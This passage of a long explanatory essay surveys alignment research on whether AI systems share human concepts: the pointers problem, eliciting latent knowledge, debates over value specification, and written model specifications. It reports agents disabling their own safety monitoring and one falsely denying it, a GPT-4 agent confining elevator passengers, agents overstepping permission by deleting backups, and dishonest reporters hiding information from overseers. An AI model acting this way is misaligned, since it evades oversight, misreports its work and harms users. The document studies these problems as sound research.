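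People and models can also share a concept but differ in how much they will give up for it. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested both in a game where an observer can pay to punish someone who has treated another person unfairly. People weighed the unfairness against the cost of punishing. The models punished in an almost all-or-none way and were less sensitive to the cost, though o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which were trained to reason step by step, were closer to people. Like the results on typicality, this suggests that models may recognise the same cases as people but grade them differently.

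The six moral foundations do not include consent or well-being as such, and how well a model represents harm is only indirect evidence of how well it represents either one. Consent is especially hard to infer from similarity, because two situations can look identical and differ only in whether somebody agreed.

### Whose concept is the human one?

Studies that compare models with humans use different groups of people as the standard. Du and colleagues used judgments from right-handed, English-speaking workers recruited online. Abe and colleagues' participants answered in Japanese, which may explain one of the larger disagreements in that study: the models strongly associated awe with beauty, but the participants did not. Abe and colleagues suggest that people connect awe with fear, while the models' ratings may reflect what writers on aesthetics say about it. Or the Japanese label may have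 had darker associations than the English word. Asking the models in Japanese instead of English made relatively little difference to their beauty ratings, but only a comparison with people from several cultures could show whose sense of awe the models had learned.

Averaging creates a further problem. In the same study, two people differed more from each other, on average, than a person did from a model. An average lies in the middle of the range, so anything close to it will be moderately close to everybody. The result therefore does not mean that the models understood people's tastes better than other people do.

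When people dispute a concept, a model's rating can be close to their average but far from what any of them thinks. Suppose half of a group think that silence never counts as consent and rate it 1 out of 9, and the other half think that it always does and rate it 9. A model that answers 5 matches the group's average but is 4 points away from every member. Xu and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing models with individuals. But if people agree poorly with one another, a model can meet the study's standard by agreeing just as poorly with each of them.

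A model may also lack a single concept to compare. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 finding by Gabriel Simmons that models adapt their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. A test that specifies no identity would measure only one version of the model's concept. Developers who want a machine to respect "the human concept" of fairness or purity therefore have to decide which people they mean, and they cannot use a measure of alignment to make that decision.

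### Ordinary and unusual cases

A high score on any of these measures is weak evidence about unusual cases, because ordinary ones dominate the total. A similarity table for 1,000 objects contains 499,500 pairs. If a model agrees with people about 990 of the objects and badly misplaces the other ten, about 98% of the pairs are unaffected. Those ten might be the cases that a machine could exploit. Odd-one-out tests have the same weakness if they use only common objects.

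Some measures miss even more. In *Semantic Alignment of AI Models*, Ashoff and Rodu (2026) argue that correct answers do not show how a model conceives of a subject, so they compare the shape of its internal space with that of a reference, such as a curated set of related words. Their method, which they also intend to work across languages, records how the points in a space cluster but not which word each point stands for. If "consent" and "obedience" swapped places in a model's space, the shape would not change.

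Chess allows a more direct test, because a variant called Chess960 keeps the rules but shuffles the pieces' starting positions. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied a model that plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level. They trained simple classifiers to read six human concepts, such as control of the centre, from the model's internal states. Their best method averaged 82% accuracy on ordinary positions but 74% on Chess960 positions, although the concepts apply equally well to both. In the model's deeper layers, which are closer to its choice of move, accuracy typically fell to 50–65%.

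Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the model relies on memorised patterns and that its deeper layers become increasingly alien. The model plays much worse at Chess960, which fits the first claim. The second claim is less secure, because a deeper layer might store the same concept in a form that a simple classifier cannot read. The classifiers may also account for some of the drop on Chess960, since they were trained on ordinary positions. New classifiers trained only on Chess960 did no better on average, but they had just 240 positions to learn from.

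## If a machine has the human concept, will it act on it?

A con artist may understand a victim's hopes better than the victim's friends do. A machine could likewise have exactly the human concept of well-being and use it only to predict what people will say. For the concept to guide the machine's actions, people have to specify that concept rather than a similar one, and the machine has to pursue what they specified.

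### The pointers problem

*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) imagines an AI that tries to learn what someone wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. In one of these worlds, an unreported genocide is taking place in a distant country, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world as highly as a similar one without a genocide. They give a low rank only to worlds where mass graves appear in pictures of the news. The AI may conclude that people object to genocide only when it is reported.

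The obvious remedy is to make the AI satisfy the person's values in reality, whatever the person believes, but it is unclear what this would mean when those values concern something that does not exist. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants the ghosts to be happy, and merely believing that they are would not be enough. If there are no ghosts, nothing in reality corresponds to what the person wants.

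Wentworth models a person as an agent with a causal model of the world. Its variables X are mostly latent, or inferred rather than observed. With a utility function u over these variables, the person chooses the action a that maximizes

E[u(X) | do(a)],

where do(a) means that the person takes action a. The expectation is the person's own estimate. The utility u(X) depends on the true values of X, which the person may never learn. Wentworth later gave the example of paying somebody to etch your name on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. If they left your name off, you would not have got what you wanted, and you might never find out.

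The pointers problem is to work out what, if anything, in the world or in a machine's model corresponds to the latent variables in a person's model. "Tree" corresponds to a pattern that even an alien could recognise, because examining one tree gives information about others, but "ghost" probably corresponds to nothing. De Blanc faced a similar problem in translating an agent's goal from its old model to its new one, but he could assume that the agent had access to both models, whereas in the pointers problem one of them is in a person's head.

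An AI trying to help a person therefore faces a dilemma. If it plans with the person's model, it will share the person's mistakes, but a better model may not contain the things the person values. Asking people to rank the AI's possible actions does not avoid the dilemma, because they can't foresee all the consequences and some actions may not fit into their model at all. For example, a premodern thinker could hardly have ranked proposals for genetic engineering.

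### Variants of the problem

Abram Demski's *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) separates five difficulties that people had tended to discuss as one.

| Problem | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Amplified values | People can't examine a whole world, so the option that looks best to them may not be the best one. |
| Compressed pointer | Nobody can write out all human values, so developers need a short instruction that makes a machine learn them. |
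| Identifiability | Many different sets of values fit the same behaviour, and some of the simplest are the exact opposite of the right ones. |
| Ontology mismatch | The machine's model may not contain the things that people value. |
| Manipulation | A machine that is still unsure what people value may gain by making their values easier to satisfy. |

Demski thinks Wentworth was mainly describing the ontology mismatch, and uses depression as an example. People speak of depression as a single underlying condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. Suppose an AI can model all the links between these problems but has no variable for depression itself, while people can think of it only as a single thing. The AI should neither aim to convince people that their depression is gone nor fall back on their cruder model, which would make it worse at helping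 them.

Wentworth looks for the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski doubts that a good translation will always exist, and suggests that the AI use whichever model people would trust, by their own standards, to track what they care about. For example, someone might trust an eminent psychiatrist's judgment of how depressed they are over their own, even if they couldn't follow the psychiatrist's theory. This avoids matching the models variable by variable, but the machine now needs the right concept of what makes a model trustworthy, and people can trust the wrong expert.

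Demski also develops the ghost example by imagining a society that explains honesty, diligence and the ban on murdering relatives by the need to keep ancestors' ghosts happy. If its members learned that there were no ghosts, they could keep these values and drop the explanation, drop both, or keep only the values they would have come to hold anyway. They might not trust their first reaction and want help thinking it through. An AI that had copied their concept of a ghost perfectly still could not determine from that concept which of these responses to assist.

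### Understanding without caring

A commenter on Wentworth's essay objected that an advanced AI would probably understand very well what people mean. In the commenter's example, a person and an alien talk for a long time and come to agree completely about what human happiness is, but the alien might still not care about it at all. The commenter proposed calling this the motivation problem and separating it from the pointers problem, since it would arise even if people had no mistaken beliefs about ghosts.

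Wentworth replied with the example of an AI trained to maximize how often he presses a button. He promises to press it in return for the design of a fusion power generator. The AI may know exactly what he means by a safe generator, but because its training rewarded button presses, it has no reason to avoid side effects that he will notice only after pressing. Wentworth thinks it is not enough for the machine to contain the concept somewhere, because people also need a way to refer to it when they build the training signal.

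He agreed that getting a machine to follow a correct specification is a further problem. The button-pressing AI needs a training signal that depends on whether the generator is safe, whereas the alien already knows what people are asking for and needs a different motive.

### The guarded diamond

If a machine has the right concept, people might be able to use that concept by asking the machine questions. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examine why the answers might be unreliable. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. People judge whether the forecast video looks good, and the AI searches for actions that lead to good-looking videos. Some of these actions might replace the diamond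 with a fake or tamper with the camera.

To forecast the video correctly in such a case, the predictor has to take the tampering into account, and in that sense it has the information that the diamond is gone. If people could get an honest answer to "Is the diamond still there?", they could reject the plan even if the system placed no value on diamonds.

Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, a part that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions. Developers would train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer and hope its answers stay truthful in harder ones. But at least two kinds of reporter would do well in training. A "direct translator" converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. A "human simulator" answers with what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions.

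| What happens | Translator's answer: is the diamond there? | Simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Yes |
| A robber visibly takes it | No | No |
| A robber takes it and fakes the video perfectly | No | Yes |

Only the last case distinguishes the two reporters, and people can't label it correctly because they can't detect it. Let z be the predictor's internal state, v the video and a the actions. The translator computes some function g(z) and the simulator some function h(v, a). In every training example,

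g(z) = h(v, a),

so both have the same error. If the people who label the examples sometimes make mistakes, the simulator even does better, because it copies them.

Two goals also fitted the CoinRun agent's training equally well, but its designers could distinguish them by moving the coin. The vault's designers can't run a similar test for tampering that nobody would recognise.

### Why the proposed fixes failed

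Christiano and colleagues tested ideas on paper. One researcher proposed a training method, and another looked for any conceivable situation in which it would produce a dishonest reporter. They rejected the method if they found a single plausible case.

Some of the methods aimed to improve the training data. For example, a person could secretly tamper with the vault and then label the results, using knowledge that an observer would lack. But a reporter could still pass by simulating an observer careful enough to check for every trick a person could devise. That reporter would miss a trick that relied on physics unknown to humans. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but a network might learn some facts in training far more efficiently than people could by any process they could follow. People could instead adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, but that model might not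 contain anything they would recognise as a diamond.

Other methods would penalize the simulator for how it works. The simulator has to represent a person's whole way of reasoning, while the translator only has to relate human concepts to the predictor's. A penalty on complexity should therefore favour the translator, unless the predictor is so large that the translator becomes the more complex of the two. This could happen because the translator's complexity may grow with the predictor, whereas the simulator's depends only on the human model.

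A more ingenious penalty would discourage the reporter from using results that the predictor computes late. The predictor computes the video last, after it has computed what happens to the diamond, so the penalty should hinder the simulator. But suppose a robber first rigs the camera to show the diamond permanently, and will steal it only if nobody can tell. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can compute that people will believe the diamond is safe before it can compute whether the robber will take it. A reporter penalized for using late results could then answer that the diamond is safe.

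The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for further ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* (2022) lists awards totalling $274,000 but no complete solution. One winning proposal considered a series of cases in which a robber puts a screen in front of the camera faster and faster. Once the screen goes up between two video frames, the simulator's answer jumps from "stolen" to "safe", while the translator's hardly changes. Developers could therefore penalize reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state changes only slightly. But if the predictor stores its knowledge as something like sentences, adding the word "not" changes the meaning a lot while barely changing the state, so developers could end up penalizing the translator instead.

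Another group of proposals would reward the reporter when its answers helped a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. A dishonest reporter could pass useful information to the second AI through its choice of words. Even if developers controlled the wording, the reporter could encode information in its answers to questions that people could not check.

These failures are hypothetical. They show that no proposal is guaranteed to work, but ordinary training might still produce a translator most of the time. Christiano and colleagues also considered some of their own counterexamples weak, especially those against proposals to limit the reporter's computing time and to check its answers for consistency. Christiano put the chance that there is a method that works in the worst case at perhaps 50%.

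### What later work has achieved

Experiments on language models give some reason for optimism outside the worst case. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), Collin Burns and colleagues found that models represent whether statements are true even when their answers are unreliable. Alex Mallen and Nora Belrose later trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question. They then tested how well a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, could tell right answers from wrong ones. The best probe recovered 89% of the accuracy lost when "Bob" appeared, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train it.

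In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies that suited a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. In every setting, the methods that worked best had an auditor write the beginning of a reply and let the model continue, which revealed the secret without looking inside the model. *MechELK* (2026) combines several ways of reading and changing a model's internal state, and reports finding the relevant knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive.

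In all these experiments, the researchers knew the right answers and could check their results against them, but Christiano and colleagues were concerned with facts that no person could verify. The tests may also be too easy. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the datasets used to test methods that train on easy questions, or without labels, differ from many real datasets in ways that could make the results look too good.

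It is also uncertain what a truth probe detects. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its probes may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is, rather than to whether the model believes it. In a model that predicts human text, a likely statement may be one that people would make, so such a probe could be reading a human simulator.

Newer methods train the reporter differently. *Split Personality Training* gives the model a second persona with access to the model's internal states. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model on evaluators ranging from poor to good, so that developers can later ask it to behave as it would for an ideal one. Both rely on the model to generalise as intended. A model that had seen only human evaluators might treat the ideal evaluator as a very careful person, who would still believe a perfect fake.

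### Do language models refute the early worry?

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) argues that GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, could distinguish good outcomes from bad ones almost as well as an average person, and would say which was which when asked. Barnett adds that it usually did what people meant rather than what they literally said, and concludes that developers would soon be able to use a model's answers as an adequate "human value function".

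Matthew Barnett argued that MIRI had expected it to be hard both to specify human values and to get a machine to pursue them, and that the first was turning out easier than expected. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI's researchers had expected machines not to understand them. Ben Garfinkel had earlier raised a similar doubt in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. He pointed out that machines have learned to recognise faces and fly helicopters, though nobody can specify these skills precisely, and asked why they should not learn human preferences too.

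Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligent machine to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said the complexity of human values mattered because all of it had to get into the machine's preferences, which is much harder than getting it into its predictions. He compared better predictions to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would be useful if such a machine could work but don't solve the main problem.

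### What the early texts claimed

Both sides can find support in what MIRI's researchers wrote. In Yudkowsky's essay on the hidden complexity of wishes, someone whose mother is trapped in a building wishes for her to be further from its centre. A wish-granting device might do this by throwing her out. Yudkowsky comments, "You failed to ask for what you really wanted." Barnett reads the essay as saying that the difficulty is putting all of a person's judgments into the wish. This reading is natural because the device does exactly what the wish specifies.

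Both sides cite a 2016 paper by Nate Soares of MIRI. Barnett quotes its statement that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Soares replied by pointing to the abstract, which states that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". In a 2017 talk, Soares said that most of the critical work is in "designing an effective value learning process" and in connecting the machine's search for good actions to the result of that process. His example was Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods a room because Mickey's instruction to fill a cauldron leaves out other things he cares about.

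Rob Bensinger's essay about a genie that knows but doesn't care also has two readings. Bensinger warned that a superintelligent machine would come to understand human values but still act on whatever its programmers had written at the start. Programmers couldn't just tell it to become friendly, because there would be "no ghost in the machine to know exactly what we mean". Barnett points out that this genie cares a great deal about its instructions, just not about the intentions behind them.

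MIRI's 2017 technical agenda is the clearest evidence for Yudkowsky's side. It says that a machine may work out the intended goals, but that "the system must also somehow be deliberately constructed to pursue them". Its example is that people understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but still use contraceptives. Yudkowsky had made the same distinction in his 2008 exchange with Legg about *Magical Categories*.

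The texts therefore show that MIRI did not expect machines to be too stupid to understand people. They also repeatedly present the choice of objective as a serious problem of its own. This counts against the claim that MIRI's researchers thought only motivation was hard, and Barnett is right about that history.

Barnett is also right that something unexpected happened. In 2010, Yudkowsky replied "Well said" to a remark that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. If so, machines would have learned to understand instructions too late for developers to use that ability. Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted such good language models so early. An assistant that fills the cauldron and stops is evidence against the story of the broom, at least for similar systems.

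It is less clear that GPT-4 provides the function that MIRI's researchers said was missing. Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky and others explained alignment, described the ideal as a function that takes "a complete but purely physical description of the universe" and returns the universe's value. GPT-4 judges descriptions written in words. If a description wrongly says that the diamond is safe, even a perfect judge of descriptions will approve the plan that lost it. Barnett's proposal therefore depends on solving much of the problem that Christiano and colleagues described, at least for plans too complicated for people to check.

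### Would a good judge be enough?

One participant in the discussion summed up Barnett's position as saying that developers can now specify human values very briefly, by having a program call GPT and ask what is good. Barnett thought this reasonably accurate. A critic answered that "dial a random phone number and ask" is just as short, and that nobody thinks it solves alignment. Another reader pointed out that a stranger on the phone would be slow and know little about the decision, whereas a language model built into the system could use everything the system knows.

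Another objection is that as a machine's model of the world improves, it becomes easier to refer to anything in that model, including the wrong goals. Suppose training favours simple goals, so that each extra bit needed to specify a goal halves its probability. If the intended goal takes 1,000 bits and a rival takes 990, the rival is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely. If a better model reduces these lengths to 30 and 20 bits, the rival is still 1,024 times as likely. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. They show only that a shorter description of human values doesn't help unless it shrinks by more bits than the descriptions of rival goals.

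Bensinger argued that machines learn facts more reliably than values because reality "bites back" when a machine has false beliefs. Its predictions fail, whereas a machine with the wrong preferences can predict just as well. A critic replied that developers can penalize bad behaviour as consistently as false predictions. Bensinger answered that this would not catch a machine whose goal was to calculate digits of pi but which expected to calculate more of them by doing what its trainers wanted. It would earn the same rewards as a machine with the intended goal.

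Others asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 predicts human preferences without sharing them. Its good behaviour fits both possibilities. The experiments on emergent misalignment offer some evidence that a language model can start behaving badly without losing what it knows, since the model trained on poisonous fish recipes largely kept its factual knowledge. But the researchers had deliberately trained it on harmful answers, so the result does not show that ordinary training produces a similar gap between knowledge and behaviour.

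Soares thought the hard part of specification was finding concepts that are "robustly worth optimizing for", and that no set of answers to moral dilemmas would provide them. He accepted that sufficiently careful people could specify them indirectly, for example by telling a machine to work out what they would want after much reflection. But he expected that small errors in GPT's model of people would become large ones if a superintelligent machine acted on it. Barnett thought it unreasonable to demand better moral judgment from a machine than people have. One reader suspected that by "human values" Barnett meant what people say when asked, while MIRI meant what they would conclude under ideal conditions.

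How accurate the judge must be depends on how the machine uses its verdicts. An assistant that considers a few ordinary ways to carry out a request will rarely come across the judge's mistakes. A machine that searches millions of plans for the highest score is likely to find them, just as the cost-minimizing agent found the cheapest false smile. Barnett wrote a year later that people around 2015 had imagined machines that follow a fixed goal to its extreme, and that language models generally don't behave like this. That is good evidence about assistants, but it doesn't show that their verdicts would stay reliable under such a search.

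People also disagree about how closely a machine's motives must match human ones. Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that a machine with somewhat alien motives might still be reliable enough for real use, even in situations unlike its training. He is more optimistic about this than Yudkowsky and Soares, but he thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on machines to turn down chances to take power if they are smarter than people and have strange drives.

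## What do values written in plain language leave to the model's own concepts?

Barnett suggested that a language model's answers could serve as a human value function. Developers already do something similar when they describe in ordinary prose how a model should behave and have models use the description to produce or grade training examples.

*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models. Anthropic uses the text to generate training data and rank responses, according to Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) reports that it replaced a 2023 version because Claude struggled to apply the old guidelines to new situations. The new version is 84 pages long. Its main intended reader is Claude,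 as Mor, Abend and colleagues point out in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. It explains the reasons for its values, and Sotala and de Font-Reaulx thought a machine would need such reasons to extend a rule.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's Model Spec as written mainly for people, with a mixture of hard rules, defaults that users can change, and worked examples. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values for its models: being faithful to what people intend, causing as little harm as possible, being honest and open, helping people make their own choices, and acting with care. It made the change because models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

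Both companies keep some firm prohibitions, such as Anthropic's ban on helping with bioweapons. But both now rely heavily on broad value words, and the model has to supply much of their meaning.

### How a word becomes a training signal

Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI 'constitution'* (2026) quotes a requirement that Claude not "kill or disempower" humanity. It is fairly clear what counts as killing, but not what counts as disempowering. For example, a government that lets an AI system draft its laws and passes them unread has given up much of its power, even though nobody seized it.

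Suppose an official asks for a plan to automate a ministry's decisions, and a model has to rank two responses under a rule against disempowerment. Response A is an efficient plan with no human involvement. Response B is slower but lets officials overrule the system. If the model's concept of disempowerment covers only takeovers by force, both responses comply and the model may rank A higher for its efficiency. If the concept also covers a gradual loss of control, the model will rank B higher.

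A common way to turn rankings into rewards uses the formula

r(A) − r(B) = log[p / (1 − p)],

where r is the reward for a response and p is the share of rankings that favour A. If graders favour A 90% of the time, A earns about 2.2 points more than B. If they favour it 10% of the time, it earns 2.2 points less. If they are evenly split, the two responses earn the same, and the new model's choice between them will depend on what it learned elsewhere. In each case, the graders' reading of one word helps to determine how the new model treats such requests, even if nobody at the company ever considered the question. If that model later writes training data for its successor, it may pass the reading on.

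*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) traces the word "harm" through constitutional AI, Anthropic's original method for training models on written principles. A model first answers a range of potentially harmful requests. A copy of the model criticises each answer in light of a randomly chosen principle, and the model revises the answer. After several rounds, developers train a new model on the revisions. A model then judges which of two responses better follows a principle, and these judgments guide further training by reinforcement learning.

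A model has to interpret a plain-language principle both when it criticises an answer and when it compares two responses. Given the rule "minimize harm", it might count only physical injury, or it might include emotional and reputational damage. It might also switch between these readings from one example to the next, and the method has no step to detect this.

He and colleagues also gave GPT-4 Asimov's laws and the job of operating an elevator. A passenger mentioned a lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple who seemed unaware of it later asked for the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in to protect them from harm. It eventually let them out, saying that confining them any longer could do more harm than good. This is one conversation with an old model, but it shows that a rule against harm can leave a model to decide for itself how the harm of confinement compares with the risk of infection.

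### What counts as permission?

An agent also has to work out what its user has allowed. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a principle that the company added to the Spec in September 2025 allows an agent to act only with "explicit or implicit agreement" on what it may do, which subgoals it may pursue and what costs it may incur, much as a consultant works within an agreed scope. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the October 2026 version adds guidance on using conversations, memories and other context to understand people's intentions.

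An agent can check for explicit agreement by rereading the conversation, but its judgment of implicit agreement depends on its concept of permission. For example, if a user asks an agent to free some disk space, the agent has to decide whether the user has agreed to the deletion of old backups. Most people would think about whether the owner might miss the backups.

Suppose a grader is judging whether the agent stayed within its scope. If the grader counts every useful step as implicitly permitted, the agent will earn full reward for deleting the backups, and it may learn that permission covers whatever a task requires. This concept works for most tasks, because people usually allow the steps their requests require, but it fails when the most convenient step is one the user would have refused.

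In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards. One then falsely told its user that it had left the monitoring in place. OpenAI suggested the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation".

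The agents' concept of permission may have been too broad, or they may have had the ordinary concept but given more weight to finishing the task. The false denial fits the second explanation slightly better, since an agent that believed it had permission would have less reason to hide what it had done. But the agent might also have been mistaken about its own work. Clearer examples of permission would help if the concept was too broad, but might do little for an agent that understands what permission is and acts without it.

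### Stress-testing a specification

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for requests that force a model to choose between values. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, sampled 150,000 random pairs, and had three models write requests in which the paired values conflict. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph, with no caveats, promising that a move to cloud computing will halve IT costs. The researchers also generated versions that favoured one value or the other. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios, from which they selected a diverse set of about 300,000.

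Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to the requests. Claude 4 Opus then scored how strongly each response favoured each of the two values, from 0 for extreme opposition to 6 for extreme support. The researchers measured disagreement as

D = max(SD₁, SD₂),

where SD₁ and SD₂ are the standard deviations of the models' scores for the two values. They counted a D of 1.5 or more as high. If six models scored 2 on a value and the other six scored 5, D would be at least 1.5.

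At least two models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000 scenarios, and most models diverged substantially from one another in more than 70,000. These numbers are weak evidence of how often models disagree in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to cause conflict. They also don't show that any one specification is ambiguous, since the models came from four companies with different aims.

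The researchers therefore also checked responses from five OpenAI models against the Model Spec of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each given the whole Spec, decided by majority vote whether each response complied. All five models failed in 0.7% of the scenarios where they disagreed least and in 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. If five very different responses all break the rules, there may be no response that follows them. In some scenarios, giving information would break a safety principle, while withholding it would break the instruction to assume good intentions.

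The graders often disagreed about what the Spec required. Across 5,000 responses, Claude 4 Sonnet found problems with 48.1%, o3 with 35.5% and Gemini with 36.5%. Pairs of graders agreed between 68% and 77% of the time. Given how often each found problems, they would have agreed a little over half the time by chance. Fleiss' kappa for the three was 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

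One of their disagreements was about honesty. A parent had asked for a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and the model provided one. o3 judged this acceptable because the curriculum contained no falsehoods, but Claude 4 Sonnet judged that deliberately omitting well-established theories violated the requirement to be factually accurate. A model could therefore learn a different concept of honesty from the same text depending on which grader's verdicts it was trained on.

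People might not agree much more often, since Zhang and colleagues consider many of these questions subjective for humans too. OpenAI has also revised the Spec several times since the study. In March 2026 it acknowledged that "Be honest" is a good value but not a complete decision procedure. It explained that the Spec's rule against lying allows politeness but not white lies that could amount to flattery against the user's interests. This answers one question about what counts as honest, but not the one about the curriculum.

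The problem also arises when values don't conflict. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements about behaviour. In one example, GPT-4.1 was supposed to be "rationally optimistic" but offered the user unrealistic guarantees.

### Writing rules that leave less open

Legal systems have long had to apply general words to cases nobody foresaw. He and colleagues point out that courts can follow precedent, strike down laws that are too vague and review one another's interpretations, but constitutional AI has no comparable safeguards. As substitutes, they tested both rewriting a rule repeatedly to reduce disagreement about what it requires and telling the models how to interpret the rule, much as legal principles guide a judge.

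They measured disagreement by entropy. For a yes-or-no verdict, if a share p of a panel judges that a response complies, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

An evenly split panel has an entropy of 1 bit, a panel split nine to one has about 0.47 bits, and a unanimous panel has none. Both methods significantly reduced entropy on 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

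Greater consistency should make the training signal less noisy, but it doesn't show that the panel applies the rule as its writers intended. If every model on the panel counted only physical injury as harm, the entropy would be zero even if the writers had also meant to include humiliation and financial ruin. Models trained on similar text could easily share that misreading.

More precise rules can also miss similar cases. A rule that named a maximum dose of Tylenol would settle the case of the user who had taken 8,000 milligrams, but it would not help with an overdose of another drug. He et al. accept that broad standards can suit an uncertain future better than rigid rules. But they think such standards are especially risky for AI because it lacks institutions to correct misinterpretations.

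Worked examples can show where a boundary lies without replacing the general word. OpenAI tries to use hard cases near important boundaries, but Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new examples in the October version have overdetermined answers. If several readings of a principle lead to the same answer, the example cannot show which reading is right, which is the same weakness that the labelled smiles have in Yudkowsky's argument.

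### Many requirements instead of one objective

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, propose replacing a single objective with many separate requirements, then asking whether success on some of them carries over to others. Each requirement has a loss function ℓ, which measures how badly a system does on an example; a distribution D, from which the examples come; and a threshold τ, the highest acceptable average loss. The requirements themselves come from a distribution T. The aim is to find a system h that minimizes

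P₍ℓ, D, τ₎∼T [ Eₓ∼D ℓ(h, x) > τ ].

This is the probability that the system violates a requirement drawn at random from T.

The main example is a self-driving car that learns by imitating people. Suppose that hazards make up one in 1,000 situations. Car A has an average loss of 0.10 in ordinary driving and 0.90 in hazards, while car B has losses of 0.12 and 0.10. Averaged over all situations, A has the lower loss, about 0.101 compared with 0.120 for B. If ordinary driving and hazards are instead separate requirements, with maximum losses of 0.15 and 0.20, B meets both. A fails the hazard requirement, and no improvement in its ordinary driving can make up for that.

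One of their results gives developers a way to test a finished system. They draw n new requirements from T, test the system on k new examples for each, and accept it only if its average loss is within the threshold every time. Suppose that a bad system is one that exceeds the threshold by more than γ on more than a share ε of all requirements. To keep the probability of accepting a bad system to at most δ, it is enough to choose

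k = ln 2 / (2γ²) and n = 2 ln(1/δ) / ε,

rounded up. With losses between 0 and 1, k examples are enough to detect a violation larger than γ at least half the time. Each new requirement therefore catches a bad system with a probability of at least ε/2, and the system's chance of passing all n is at most (1 − ε/2)ⁿ, which is no more than δ. With γ = 0.1 and both ε and δ at 5%, developers need 120 requirements and 35 examples of each, or 4,200 examples in total.

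The guarantee assumes that developers draw the requirements and examples independently and that the system is fixed before the test. If they use the results to improve the system, they need new requirements to test it again.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give a training method that repeatedly puts more weight on the requirements a system is failing. The method produces a set of models and picks one at random for each use. They prove that the average loss over these choices can meet every training requirement. The proof assumes that some single model could meet almost all possible requirements with room to spare, and that ordinary training comes close to the best available model for every weighting. The contradictions Zhang and colleagues found in the Model Spec threaten the first assumption, although thresholds that tolerate occasional failures might allow for rare conflicts. It is still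 an open question when success on the training requirements will extend to new ones.

For values such as well-being, much depends on who writes the requirements and who scores the answers. If a language model scores whether a response is harmful, its concept of harm becomes part of the loss function, and a system could pass every test by satisfying the wrong concept. Tests can also miss rare cases. If one requirement in 1,000 concerns users who feel well but are in danger, a test with 120 requirements would have about an 11% chance of including one, and a system could fail all such requirements while staying well within the 5% allowance. Developers could give these cases more weight, but only if they had thought of them. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest using AI agents to look for missing requirements, but warn that the agents may have the same blind spots as the system under test.

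### Familiar words and unusual cases

The best argument for plain language is that it lets developers use concepts they could never fully write out. A model can interpret the word "harm" using everything it has learned about injuries, debts, insults and overdoses. A current language model asked to tidy a table will usually assume that it shouldn't break the dishes, unlike the robot rewarded for clearing one. Models also agree fairly well with people about ordinary concepts. The public can read and dispute a written rule, unlike a reward function hidden in a network. When a model surprises people, they can look for the passage that was supposed to govern its behaviour.

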